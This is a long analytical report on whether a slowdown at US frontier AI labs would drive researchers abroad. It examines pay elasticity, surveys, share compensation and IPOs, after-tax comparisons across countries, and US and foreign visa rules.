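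A slowdown doesn't change family ties or the burden of moving, only how much that burden matters relative to other factors. A researcher bears it once, but the other factors add up for as long as the slowdown lasts, so the case for moving grows with the slowdown's length. Moving can also mean losing the option to return. Metz and Tan report in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* that many Chinese researchers in the United States are wary even of travelling abroad because officials might not let them back in.

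The example also uses one researcher's weights, and other researchers would have different ones. Specialists in very large training runs would be the most likely to look abroad, and they may also be the people foreign labs most want, so an average probability of leaving could understate how much know-how leaves.

### How strongly top inventors respond to pay

The best evidence on how much pay matters comes from research on taxes. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2015) used patent records from 1977 to 2000 to follow inventors in eight rich countries, and fitted a logit model to where they lived. It focused on "superstars", the top 1 per cent of inventors by citations to their patents. A country may become more attractive for other reasons in the year it cuts taxes, so the study compared superstars with less-cited inventors in the same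 country and year, who were less likely to earn enough to pay the top rate.

The study estimates an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of superstars in a country when the share of income they keep after tax rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity was about 0.03 for domestic superstars and about 1 for foreign ones.

Foreign inventors' elasticity can be about thirty times that of domestic inventors without foreigners caring thirty times as much about money. In a logit model, a person's elasticity is $\alpha(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability that the person chooses that country, and the estimates imply an $\alpha$ of about 1.2 for both groups. An inventor with a 97.5 per cent chance of staying at home then has an elasticity of 0.03, while one with a 15 per cent chance of choosing a particular foreign country has an elasticity of about 1. Akcigit and colleagues attribute the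 gap to the formula and to the fact that most inventors stay at home, though simpler comparisons between countries also show a larger response among foreigners.

For the United States, the estimated elasticity is 0.003 for domestic superstar inventors and 0.97 for foreign ones. Neither figure quite fits a foreign-born researcher who already works in San Francisco. The foreign group includes people who live elsewhere and might come, and a settled researcher is far more likely than those people to be in the country next year. If that likelihood is 90 per cent, the formula gives an elasticity of 0.12, so a 10 per cent pay cut across all US employers would reduce the number who stay by a little over 1 per cent. The patent records behind the estimates also don't include nationality. An inventor's "home" is the country where they first appear in the data, so some immigrants count as domestic.

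Modest pay cuts would therefore probably cause few researchers to leave, but they could do more to discourage others from coming. When the United States cut its top tax rate from 50 to 28 per cent under a 1986 reform, growth in the number of foreign superstar inventors there rose from 6.8 to 16.4 per cent a year. Growth among foreign inventors ranked between the top 10 and top 25 per cent barely changed. A slowdown that made American jobs less lucrative could have the opposite effect, and a study that counted only departures would miss it.

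Akcigit and colleagues also found that inventors respond less to a country's tax rate when their company does more of its inventing there. Inventors may accept lower pay to be near the main research site, or the company may decide where they work; the data can't separate the two explanations. If the first explanation is right, a slowdown at the main site would weaken one reason people stay.

Legal barriers can outweigh pay. The international patent filings the study used list no Russian nationals working in the other countries before the Soviet Union collapsed. Afterwards, top Russian inventors were more likely to live in countries with low top tax rates.

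All of this evidence is old, and China was not among the eight countries. It also concerns people who could do much the same work wherever they lived. Frontier researchers often can't, because few employers have enough chips. That probably makes them less responsive to pay than the inventors were.

### What researchers say they want

Surveys cover factors that tax records leave out. For *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey took place in autumn 2019, before ChatGPT was released, so the answers are now mostly of historical interest. Asked what would matter in a move to another country, 91 per cent chose professional opportunities, 79 per cent lifestyle and culture, 66 per cent the political climate, 60 per cent personal relations and 47 per cent ease of immigration. Respondents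 could choose any number of factors, so the percentages show how many people care about each one, but little about how much pay or computing power they would give up for it.

Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020), in *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, surveyed people with AI doctorates from top US universities. Among those who had chosen to leave the country, 58 per cent cited job opportunities as highly relevant and 57 per cent cited family and friends. So family seems to matter about as often as work to people who leave. If US labs slowed, the first researchers to go would probably be those who already have family reasons to leave but stay for a good job in America.

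In the 2019 survey, 53 per cent of respondents with a first degree from China put their chance of moving there within three years above one in four. That is a low threshold, and people seem to report such chances more often than they move. Among all respondents living in the United States, 63 per cent gave at least one other country a chance above one in four. If their estimates had been accurate, at least 16 per cent would have left within three years. Yet at most 13 of the 100 Chinese-origin authors whom Sheehan tracked left within six years. The two groups differ, but the comparison is a reason to discount such survey answers.

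Firmer plans may be better predictors. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) reports that about 12 per cent of people with American science and engineering doctorates leave the US within five years and 25 per cent within fifteen, which is consistent with graduates' stated intentions.

Newer surveys are less directly relevant. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a survey of 1,000 American researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health, in which 13 per cent said their labs had lost researchers to other countries. This suggests that worse conditions at home can push scientists abroad. But these are biomedical labs, and the figure counts a lab that lost one person the same as a lab that lost ten.

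For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities, including staff at the leading labs, in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their answers are evidence about beliefs, the term $B$ in the model. There appears to be no published survey of where lab staff would go if their work slowed down.

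### Why staff might make a lab afraid to pause

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post on LessWrong written after this revolt, applies its lesson to a "conditional pause", in which a lab stops training stronger models once they become too dangerous. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) The argument has four steps:

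1. A sudden pause would hurt the staff who train frontier models most. Some would have to change roles, and others would have little to do or might lose their jobs.
2. These people can credibly threaten to leave. They have high status and long-standing connections, which help them win over colleagues, and rival labs want them.
3. They would take special skills and inside knowledge with them, which would speed up rivals that had not paused.
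4. A lab that expects this has a strong incentive never to pause, and labs that do pause will keep losing people to labs that don't.

The post adds that moving can harm everyone else, because each departure helps another lab reach dangerous capabilities, and any lab that reaches them may fail to stop.

The second step is easy to believe for moves within the United States. Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, two of Google DeepMind's best-known researchers, announced within two days of each other in June 2026 that they were leaving for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). But the 2023 revolt at OpenAI is a poor guide to how staff would respond to a pause, because employees were defending a popular boss and Microsoft had offered to hire them all.

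The argument also depends on a rival still training. In the invented example, the researcher has a 55 per cent chance of joining a rival if only one lab slows and a 14 per cent chance if they all do. If every US lab slows, researchers who want to keep doing frontier work have to threaten to emigrate, and fewer of them could do so convincingly. The pauses of 2026 show that labs can pause briefly despite the fear of losing staff, but they were too short to test the argument properly.

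### Pause roles, paid leave and other remedies

The post's remedies are mostly meant to make staying more attractive. A lab could warn staff early, perhaps by running an internal prediction market on the chance of a pause within a given period. It could keep an up-to-date restructuring plan so that fewer people lose their roles, offer paid leave to those who are unhappy, and build a culture that honours small personal sacrifices for safety. Agreements between companies to pause together would instead make the rival's offer less attractive.

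One commenter thought pay in shares was a major omission. Shares in future profits would lose much of their value if a lab stopped advancing, so the commenter wanted labs to pay staff mainly in money that would hold its value. Another commenter suggested that labs buy back employees' shares. In the invented example, halving pay at US labs raises the chance of going home from 19 to 31 per cent, so protecting the value of pay could matter as much as any new role.

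Another commenter proposed giving every employee a "pause role", a research project or team to join if a pause began, but doubted that a large company could switch its work within weeks. Someone else replied that software companies reorganise all the time. They added that people who keep servers running or clean data could carry on much as before, and that the relatively few researchers who had to change direction probably already had ideas for safety projects. This reply became more plausible in 2026, when OpenAI moved resources to safety work during a pause. A harder problem is that the right projects depend on why the lab pauses, which nobody knows in advance.

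The most sceptical commenter objected to the expense, because a lab that pays people not to advance capabilities spends its savings while giving up its lead. On this view, talent is scarce only because so few people have had access to large clusters, and paid leave would help only until tens of thousands of newcomers had learned the work. Self-improving AI could eventually replace the missing experts with computing power.

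This objection is strongest against a long pause by one lab. If every lab slowed, newcomers in the United States would have no frontier runs to learn from either. Paid leave also lets a researcher's knowledge go out of date, as a long non-compete does, so they may prefer to leave while other employers still want them. A good pause role avoids this, so it is probably the better remedy for people who care more about their work than their pay.

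### Whether signing a statement predicts staying

Many of the staff who train frontier models might be relieved by a pause, although the employee-incentive argument assumes they would be angry. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, used to wish that big training wins were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder.

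Both signed the July statement on pacing AI development. By September it had more than 1,300 signatures, according to Fortune (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an early count by Andrew Trask, who compared signatures with each company's head count on LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. These rates understate support among researchers, because the head counts include other staff and those who didn't sign aren't necessarily opposed. Senior researchers seem to have signed at much higher rates.

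Signing *Pacing the Frontier* is weak evidence that a researcher would stay. The statement didn't call for an immediate slowdown, and one signatory from OpenAI wrote that they were "not in favor of stopping". Signing also carried little risk at companies that endorsed the statement, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did, though 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names.

People who want a slower pace also change jobs. John Schulman and Shengjia Zhao, two of the most prominent signatories, had both already left OpenAI for competitors. Strong beliefs can even lead people to leave a lab that doesn't slow down. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety two months before any of the equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The same beliefs might well have kept Coxon at a lab that had slowed down.

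The public list had 867 names in late July. Someone could test the link directly by recording where those people work a year or two later and comparing them with colleagues who didn't sign. The comparison would have to match people by lab and seniority, since Anthropic's staff were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and may differ in other ways. Without a long slowdown, it would measure only ordinary job changes.

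Willingness to make a riskier promise would be stronger evidence of what researchers would do. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, suggests surveying lab staff about a conditional pledge. If enough employees at every frontier lab signed, each signatory would stop capabilities work for an agreed number of months, either by taking leave or by doing only safety research. The proposal lists reasons to refuse, including lost income, dismissal and, for some foreign staff, the loss of a visa. Someone who would accept those risks to slow AI down is unlikely to move abroad to continue capabilities work. But a foreign lab might need only a few dozen of the people who didn't sign.

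### Leaving a lab over its stance on China

Beliefs about an employer can matter as much as beliefs about AI. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who studied at Tsinghua and Stanford, joined Anthropic in October 2024 and resigned in September 2025. *My infant year as an AI researcher* (Yao, 2025) attributes about 40 per cent of the decision to strong disagreement with what it calls Anthropic's "anti-china statements", including a public reference to China as an "adversarial nation". The other 60 per cent was more complicated, and Yao said most of it involved internal information. The post also says Yao did not want to learn the field from a single lab, especially now that core research no longer appears in papers.

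Yao moved to Google DeepMind and was still there in June 2026, according to Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics) (姚顺宇)* (2026). (The Yao Shunyu who works at Tencent is a different person.) So a researcher from China who was offended by an American company's view of China went to another American company. Yao also believed that most people at Anthropic disagreed with the statement. If so, nearly all of them stayed anyway, which suggests that such disagreement alone seldom makes researchers leave.

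One case can't show how common such moves are, but it suggests that what labs say publicly about a slowdown could affect who leaves. Some Chinese-origin researchers could accept a slower pace and still object to Amodei's warnings about authoritarian states. In 2025 Yao could act on that objection and keep doing frontier research in the United States. If every US lab had slowed, Yao could not have done both.

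## Pay for top researchers in the US, China, Europe and the Gulf

Researchers at the leading US labs probably get most of their pay in company shares. A lab can hold salaries steady through a slowdown, but its share price will fall if investors expect it to fall behind competitors. Whether a slowdown makes foreign offers competitive therefore depends on how much of a researcher's pay is in shares, when those shares vest and whether the researcher can sell them.

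### Salary, bonus and shares

Salary is the smaller part of top researchers' pay. Employers that sponsor H-1B workers must report the salaries they offer, and Business Insider compared the labs' filings from early 2025. In those filings, salaries for technical staff averaged about $292,000 at OpenAI and $387,500 at Anthropic, where the highest was $690,000.

Labs use bonuses mainly to keep people. In August 2025, while Meta was recruiting heavily, OpenAI promised bonuses to about a third of its staff. The Verge reported that the most sought-after researchers would get several million dollars each, paid quarterly over two years.

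Share grants are much larger. OpenAI's averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across a staff of roughly 4,000, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). That is about 34 times what big tech companies typically paid before they went public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*, and the grants totalled 46 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, compared with an average of about 6 per cent at 18 tech companies. Researchers probably get more than salespeople, but a few very large grants pull the average above what a typical researcher receives.

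A grant "vests", or becomes the employee's, in stages, usually over four years. Nothing vests in the first twelve months, a period known as the cliff. OpenAI has abolished its cliff (Walker, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). This helps it recruit people who would otherwise risk leaving a new job with nothing, but also makes leaving again cheaper for them.

Shares give a researcher a reason to stay at a lab only until they vest. Suppose someone is granted $8 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, and leaves after one. They keep $2 million and lose $6 million. A rival that offers $4 million to make up for the loss is still $2 million short.

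### How a slowdown would change each part

If that lab's share price halves, the researcher's unvested shares are worth $3 million, and the same $4 million offer puts them $1 million ahead. When only one lab slows, its rivals' shares may also rise, which makes their offers worth more. If every US lab slows, their shares probably all fall. Employers whose pay doesn't depend on American AI shares then gain an advantage, and most of them are abroad or outside AI.

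*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 stock-market filing that it would lose to rivals if it failed to automate its own research, and that it would pace development only if the whole industry did. If that is right, a long pause by Anthropic alone should hurt its shares. The six-week delay it announced a month after the filing was too short to test this.

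A lab could protect its staff by paying them in cash. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. Paying each of its roughly 5,300 employees $1.5 million a year, the same as OpenAI's average share grant, would cost about $8 billion a year, or 6 per cent of its cash. Although Anthropic has also committed to buy about $800 billion of computing power, a lab determined to keep its researchers through a slowdown could probably afford to pay them this way.

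### Share sales and stock listings in 2026

Until recently, most lab staff were rich only on paper, because a private company's shares are hard to sell. The labs dealt with this through tender offers, in which investors or the company itself buy shares from employees. By June 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). *IPO前再套现* (李) reports that OpenAI then completed a sale of about $7 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, bringing its three largest sales to a total of more than $15 billion.

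Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. The offer price of $83 a share valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). In February it had been planning a staff share sale at a valuation of at least $350 billion (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation*).

Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other share awards, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the total value at $232 billion, or about $44 million per employee. That average is higher than the typical holding, which is probably nearer $10 million, because outside estimates cited by Cameron suggest that up to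 2,800 people hold more than $10 million and 600 early employees more than $100 million.

Staff can't sell all of this yet. Non-founder directors, officers, and current and former staff could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $31 billion at that day's closing price. Further batches follow over the next year or so, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). These restrictions are separate from vesting. Someone who resigns normally keeps their vested shares and can sell them when the restriction ends, so they don't need to stay in the job until then.

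The listing therefore weakens the lab's financial hold on its staff in two ways. Staff can sell their vested shares, so their wealth no longer has to depend on the lab's future. And a researcher who already has $10 million needs the next million less, so they might follow other preferences, such as taking a lower-paid job near their parents in Hangzhou, joining a safety nonprofit in Berkeley, or staying at the lab through a slowdown they support. OpenAI's staff are less free, because the company filed confidentially for a listing in June but has set no date, and a slowdown could well delay it.

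### Meta's offers in 2025

The best-known figures for AI pay date from the summer of 2025, when Meta was hiring for its superintelligence lab. Most come from press reports of private offers, and Meta disputed several of them.

In June, Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a small number of senior leaders could get offers that large, and that the money was not a simple signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta with two colleagues, publicly denied that they had received $100 million to sign.

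Larger offers from Meta followed. Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's work on AI models, accepted more than $200 million over several years. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. The Wall Street Journal described an offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. That figure assumed top bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's shares, and a Meta spokesperson called the description inaccurate and ridiculous.

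Meta's finance chief told investors in July 2025 that pay for technical staff would be one of the main causes of higher costs in 2026. A few people almost certainly received packages worth tens of millions of dollars a year. OpenAI's average of $1.5 million in shares is a much better guide to the pay of the thousands of other researchers.

### Pay in China, Europe and the Gulf

Chinese pay rose sharply after a large tech company offered engineers at leading AI startups triple their salaries in late 2025. Recruiters quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) say core specialists with three to five years' experience at DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) or ByteDance's Seed team now routinely get 10 million yuan ($1.39 million) or more a year in cash and equity. An outside offer to a senior DeepSeek researcher has to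 reach 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) to be competitive. Recruiters have a reason to overstate pay, and these figures describe a small group, since only about a dozen Chinese companies still invest heavily in pretraining. The equity may also be hard to sell if the company is private.

European figures are scarcer and lower. On the pay website Levels.fyi, senior engineers at Google's London office report earning roughly £200,000 a year, including shares. The best-known researchers at Google DeepMind surely earn several times that. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, advertised research jobs in 2025 at up to about £145,000. French startups such as Mistral can also offer warrants, a kind of share option that France taxes more lightly than salary. Like US options, warrants are worth a lot only if the company does well.

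Gulf employers publish very little about what they pay leading AI researchers. Universities and state-backed institutes in the region typically offer a cash salary plus housing, school fees and flights home. They usually don't offer shares, so researchers have less to lose by leaving but no chance of a windfall as large as Anthropic's.

### One comparison after tax and living costs

The table compares what a single researcher without children would have left each year after tax and living costs. The San Francisco package is a $500,000 salary plus OpenAI's average share grant. The London package of £400,000 is an assumption for a senior researcher, and the Abu Dhabi package has the same gross pay to show the effect of tax. Living costs are rough assumptions. The table counts all shares as cash and converts currencies at $1.33 to the pound and 7.19 yuan to the dollar.

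| Place and package | Gross | After tax | Living costs | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | $2.00m | $0.99m | $0.12m | $0.87m |
| San Francisco, shares at half value | $1.25m | $0.65m | $0.12m | $0.53m |
| Beijing, 10m yuan | $1.39m | $0.79m | $0.06m | $0.73m |
| Shenzhen, 10m yuan with tax refund | $1.39m | $1.18m | $0.06m | $1.12m |
| Beijing, 20m yuan | $2.78m | $1.56m | $0.06m | $1.50m |
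| London, £400,000 | $0.53m | $0.30m | $0.10m | $0.20m |
| Abu Dhabi, same gross pay as London | $0.53m | $0.53m | $0.08m | $0.45m |

These are the tax rules behind it:

- **San Francisco:** federal income tax of up to 37 per cent, California income tax of up to 13.3 per cent, and payroll taxes.
- **Beijing and Shenzhen:** income tax of up to 45 per cent, which applies to taxable income above 960,000 yuan. The calculation ignores social insurance, which is small at this level. Until the end of 2027, Shenzhen and eight nearby cities can refund the tax that eligible people from overseas pay above 15 per cent, up to an annual cap. Foreigners can qualify, and so can Chinese returnees with permanent residence abroad.
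- **London:** income tax of up to 45 per cent, plus national insurance at 2 per cent on most of the pay.
- **Abu Dhabi:** no personal income tax.

Living costs make little difference at these incomes. Moving from San Francisco to Beijing saves perhaps $60,000 a year, while the Shenzhen refund alone is worth nearly $390,000.

US citizens and green-card holders would do worse than the table suggests, because the United States taxes them wherever they live. An American in the Abu Dhabi job would still owe roughly $125,000 a year in federal tax. People with $2 million or more in assets who give up citizenship, or a green card held for at least eight of the past fifteen years, generally owe tax as if they had sold everything they own. About the first $0.9 million in gains is exempt. If the outside estimates are right, more than half of Anthropic's staff could be above the $2 million threshold.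 An early employee with $50 million in unsold shares could owe many millions of dollars.

### Whether Chinese pay now exceeds American pay

Some reports in 2026 claimed that Chinese AI pay had overtaken American pay after accounting for tax and living costs. On the assumptions above, 10 million yuan in Beijing is worth more than any San Francisco package below about $1.7 million a year. The break-even point rises to about $2.6 million with the Shenzhen refund, and to about $3.4 million for 20 million yuan in Beijing.

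The claim could therefore hold for core specialists with three to five years' experience, if their American counterparts are engineers or recent PhDs earning less than $1.7 million. US labs probably employ many such people. The claim does not hold for the best-paid researchers: Deitke's reported package averages more than $60 million a year, over twenty times the highest Chinese figure. Nor does it hold for most people who joined Anthropic before 2026, because their shares are now worth several times what they were when the company granted them. The claim also does not cover ordinary Chinese AI engineers, who earn far less than 10 million yuan.

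A slowdown could make the claim true for many more people. If US lab shares halved, the San Francisco researcher in the table would go from having $140,000 a year more than the Beijing specialist to having $200,000 less. This assumes that Chinese employers keep paying 2026 rates. They might pay more to attract people leaving US labs, or less if they had many more skilled applicants.

### People who turned down large offers

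Pay best explains researchers' moves between similar jobs and is less useful for predicting who will refuse an offer. When two labs offer comparable chips, colleagues and cities, a few million dollars can determine which one a researcher chooses.

In July 2025, Wired reported that Meta had approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines Lab, that most of the offers were between $200 million and $500 million over four years, and that nobody had accepted. Meta said it had approached only a handful of people and made one sizeable offer. Tulloch refused at first but joined Meta that October on terms neither side made public. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two other co-founders, left for OpenAI in January 2026. So the refusals were short-lived, and they came in the months when a new startup's shares looked most promising.

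Amodei said the same summer that many Anthropic employees had rejected Meta's offers and that some wouldn't talk to Mark Zuckerberg. Belief in the company's mission may explain this, but anyone who expected even part of Anthropic's later rise in value also had a financial reason to refuse. Its valuation went from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to about 24 times that at its listing, though the gain per share was smaller because the company issued new shares in between.

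ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's core staff have rarely left, although outside employers would pay them 20 million yuan. They may stay because they like the work, or because they hold equity that they expect to be worth more.

The clearest evidence comes from people who gave up money, or risked losing it, with nothing comparable in return. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, at the risk of losing vested equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former staff keep such equity. Kokotajlo left out of concern about safety, as did Jacob Coxon, who gave up unvested Anthropic shares. There is no equally clear case of a researcher giving up a fortune to build more powerful AI abroad, but until now nobody has had to leave the United States to build it.

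## Visas: losing the right to stay in the US and gaining one elsewhere

If a lab closed a team, some of its researchers might have to leave the United States. Those on temporary work visas would have at most 60 days to decide what to do next, whereas citizens and green-card holders could take a year. The Trump administration has proposed abolishing the 60-day grace period.

### Work permission that depends on a job

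An H-1B lets a foreign specialist work for the employer that petitioned for it, normally for up to six years. People far enough along in applying for a green card can stay longer. An H-1B worker can start a new job as soon as the new employer files its own petition. In fiscal 2024, 71 per cent of approved petitions were for people born in India and about 12 per cent for people born in China, according to People Matters' *Rethinking talent strategies amid H-1B visa overhaul*. These figures include the staff of large outsourcing companies, so the Chinese share at frontier labs is probably higher.

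The O-1 is for people of "extraordinary ability", and well-known frontier researchers can often qualify through their publications and pay. It has no annual quota and no limit on renewals. But an O-1 holder who changes employers can't start the new job until the government approves the new employer's petition.

Foreign graduates of US universities can work for one to three years under Optional Practical Training (OPT), as NPZ Law Group's *Reports of a Possible $100,000 OPT Fee* (2026) explains. About 300,000 people are on OPT, according to Miller Mayer's *Trump Administration Considers $100,000 Fee for International Students to Work* (2026). They can change employers fairly easily, but they may spend only 90 days unemployed, or 150 if they have the extension for science and technology graduates.

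H-1B and O-1 holders get a grace period of up to 60 days after their job ends, or until their permitted stay expires, if sooner. According to Fragomen's *United States* (2026), an alert from an immigration law firm, this applies whether they resigned or lost the job, but only once per approved petition. Officials can shorten or refuse it. They rarely did so until recently, but refusals are becoming more common.

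In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed ending the grace period. It expects affected companies to either hire Americans or petition for the foreign worker again, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration proposes axing grace period for H-1B visa holders* (2026). The public comment period closed in November, and the current rule stands until DHS issues a final one. In *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, Shen (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that DHS had not shown how much work the change would save.

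### Slower work and closed teams

A slowdown without layoffs triggers none of these rules. An H-1B holder whose lab runs fewer large experiments keeps the same employer and pay. If the lab moves them from capabilities to safety research in the same office, it would rarely need to file a new petition, because the government would probably count both jobs as the same occupation.

A lab that has no work for its H-1B staff can't put them on unpaid leave. It can keep paying them, but after a year without work, an immigration officer might question whether the job in the petition still exists. Labs that plan for a pause would therefore do better to give visa holders real work than to put them on leave at full pay.

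If a lab closes a team, the 60-day grace period starts at about the same time for every H-1B and O-1 holder on it. Researchers from India and China are especially at risk because they are the least likely to have green cards.

### Why Indian and Chinese researchers wait longest

The United States issues about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for spouses and children. People born in any one country can normally receive no more than 7 per cent of them. The limit depends on birthplace, so an Indian-born researcher who has become a Canadian citizen still waits in the Indian queue.

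Each month the State Department publishes cut-off dates, and only people who joined the queue before the relevant date can get a green card. The first preference category, EB-1, includes outstanding researchers. In July 2026 its cut-off was 1 June 2023 for people born in China and 15 October 2022 for people born in India, according to UT Southwestern's *July 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026). People born in most other countries faced no cut-off.

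The second category, EB-2, is mainly for people with advanced degrees. In June 2026, its cut-off for India was 15 January 2014, according to UT Southwestern's *June 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026). In July, no Indian EB-2 green cards were available. New ones become available each October.

These dates can also move backwards. In June, the EB-1 cut-off for India was 1 April 2023, but it moved back in July. Someone who had joined the queue in January 2023 could therefore have filed the final application in June but not in July. Morgan Lewis' *US Department of State Releases August 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026) relayed a warning that the cut-off might move back further or the category might close.

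While that application is pending, the applicant can get a work permit that isn't tied to one employer, which makes a big difference if they later lose their job. Two Indian engineers on the same team could therefore face very different risks from the same closure, because one joined the queue a few months earlier.

### The bar on some Chinese graduate students

A proclamation that took effect on 1 June 2020 stops some Chinese citizens from coming to the United States for graduate study or research. It covers people who have worked for, studied at or received funding from an institution that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which uses civilian technology to strengthen the armed forces. The government has not published a list of these institutions. The rule has mostly affected graduates of universities with close defence ties, such as Beihang University and the Harbin Institute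 of Technology.

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. It covers student and exchange visas, so a Chinese researcher already at a lab on an H-1B wouldn't lose their status because of it. The rule affects labs more slowly, by reducing the number of Chinese students who enter American doctoral programmes and later apply for jobs.

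Since 15 September 2026, all new foreign students have had fixed periods of stay, according to Faegre Drinker's *DHS Final Rule Ending Duration of Status Effective September 15, 2026* (2026). Previously they could stay for as long as their course lasted. Someone whose doctorate takes longer than the fixed period must now apply for an extension.

### The $100,000 fee and its proposed successor

In September 2025 President Trump issued a proclamation requiring employers to pay $100,000 to bring in a new H-1B worker from abroad. The visa had previously cost between $2,000 and $5,000, according to *Trump wants a $103,265 fee on new H-1B visas* (Stan, 2026). Employers could avoid the charge if the government found that the person's work served the national interest.

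A federal judge in Washington upheld the $100,000 H-1B visa fee in December 2025, but another judge struck it down in June 2026 as an illegal tax (Bloomberg, *Trump H-1B charge tests bounds of fee-setting authority*, 2026). On 24 July, an appeals court in Boston refused to suspend the second ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). Trump extended the proclamation for another year in September 2026, although the government still couldn't collect the fee.

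In August the Department of Homeland Security proposed a separate fee of $103,265, this time through an ordinary regulation. Stan reported that students already in the country would be exempt, but the department's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) covers every petition under the annual quota of 85,000, including those for people with American advanced degrees. McKenzie (2026), a science-policy reporter at the American Institute of Physics, also wrote that companies would have to pay for graduates of US universities.

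The table compares the two fees, using the exemptions in Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) and Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026).

| Hire | $100,000 fee (blocked) | $103,265 fee (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Company hires someone abroad on a first H-1B | Yes | Yes |
| Company hires a foreign student in the US on a first H-1B | No | Yes |
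| University hires someone abroad | Yes | No |
| H-1B holder in the US changes employer | No | No |
| Employer extends an H-1B in the US | No | No |

The leading labs could easily afford either fee. The proposed fee is about 7 per cent of OpenAI's average share grant per employee in 2025. DHS expects it to raise about $8.78 billion a year, the amount it would collect if employers still filled all 85,000 places. That seems optimistic, because new H-1B applications at consulates fell 97 per cent under the first fee, and employers had paid it for just over 700 approved petitions, according to administration figures reported by Legal 500. Some of the missing applicants may have gone to foreign offices instead, since companies have responded to visa refusals by hiring in India and China, as Quartz's *Why America’s H-1B visa loss could be India’s gain* noted.

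Neither fee would make a lab's current staff leave. The first could give them a reason to stay, because it could make it harder to return. A researcher who spent two years in Bangalore and wanted to come back on an H-1B would need a visa from a consulate, and a startup might hesitate to pay the fee if an appeals court revived it.

Recent graduates face more uncertainty. Fragomen reported that DHS sent a rule on OPT fees to the White House for review on 20 August and had published a proposal to charge up to $100,000 by November. If both proposals took effect, a company could pay about $200,000 in fees to hire a foreign doctoral graduate through OPT and then move them to an H-1B.

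### What other countries offer

Many researchers could leave without a special programme. Chinese citizens need no visa to go home, and French citizens can work anywhere in the European Union. The programmes below matter more to an Indian researcher choosing between London and Toronto. They also matter more to someone born in China who has taken US citizenship, because China doesn't recognise dual nationality.

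The terms are roughly those in force at the start of 2026. Fees exclude lawyers and family members.

| Programme | Who qualifies | Speed and cost | Route to staying permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's K visa | Young science and technology graduates; no employer needed | Few published details | No special route; permanent residence is rare |
| UK Global Talent visa | Leaders or promising people in research or technology, usually with an expert body's endorsement; no job offer needed | Up to about 11 weeks; £766, plus £1,035 a year for health care | Settlement after three years for most researchers; citizenship usually after five |
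| EU Blue Card (German terms) | Graduates with a job paying about €50,700 or more | Up to 90 days; under €200 | Permanent residence after 21 to 27 months; citizenship after five years |
| France's talent permit | Researchers with a host institution, and skilled employees | Weeks to months; a few hundred euros | Long-term residence and citizenship, usually after five years |
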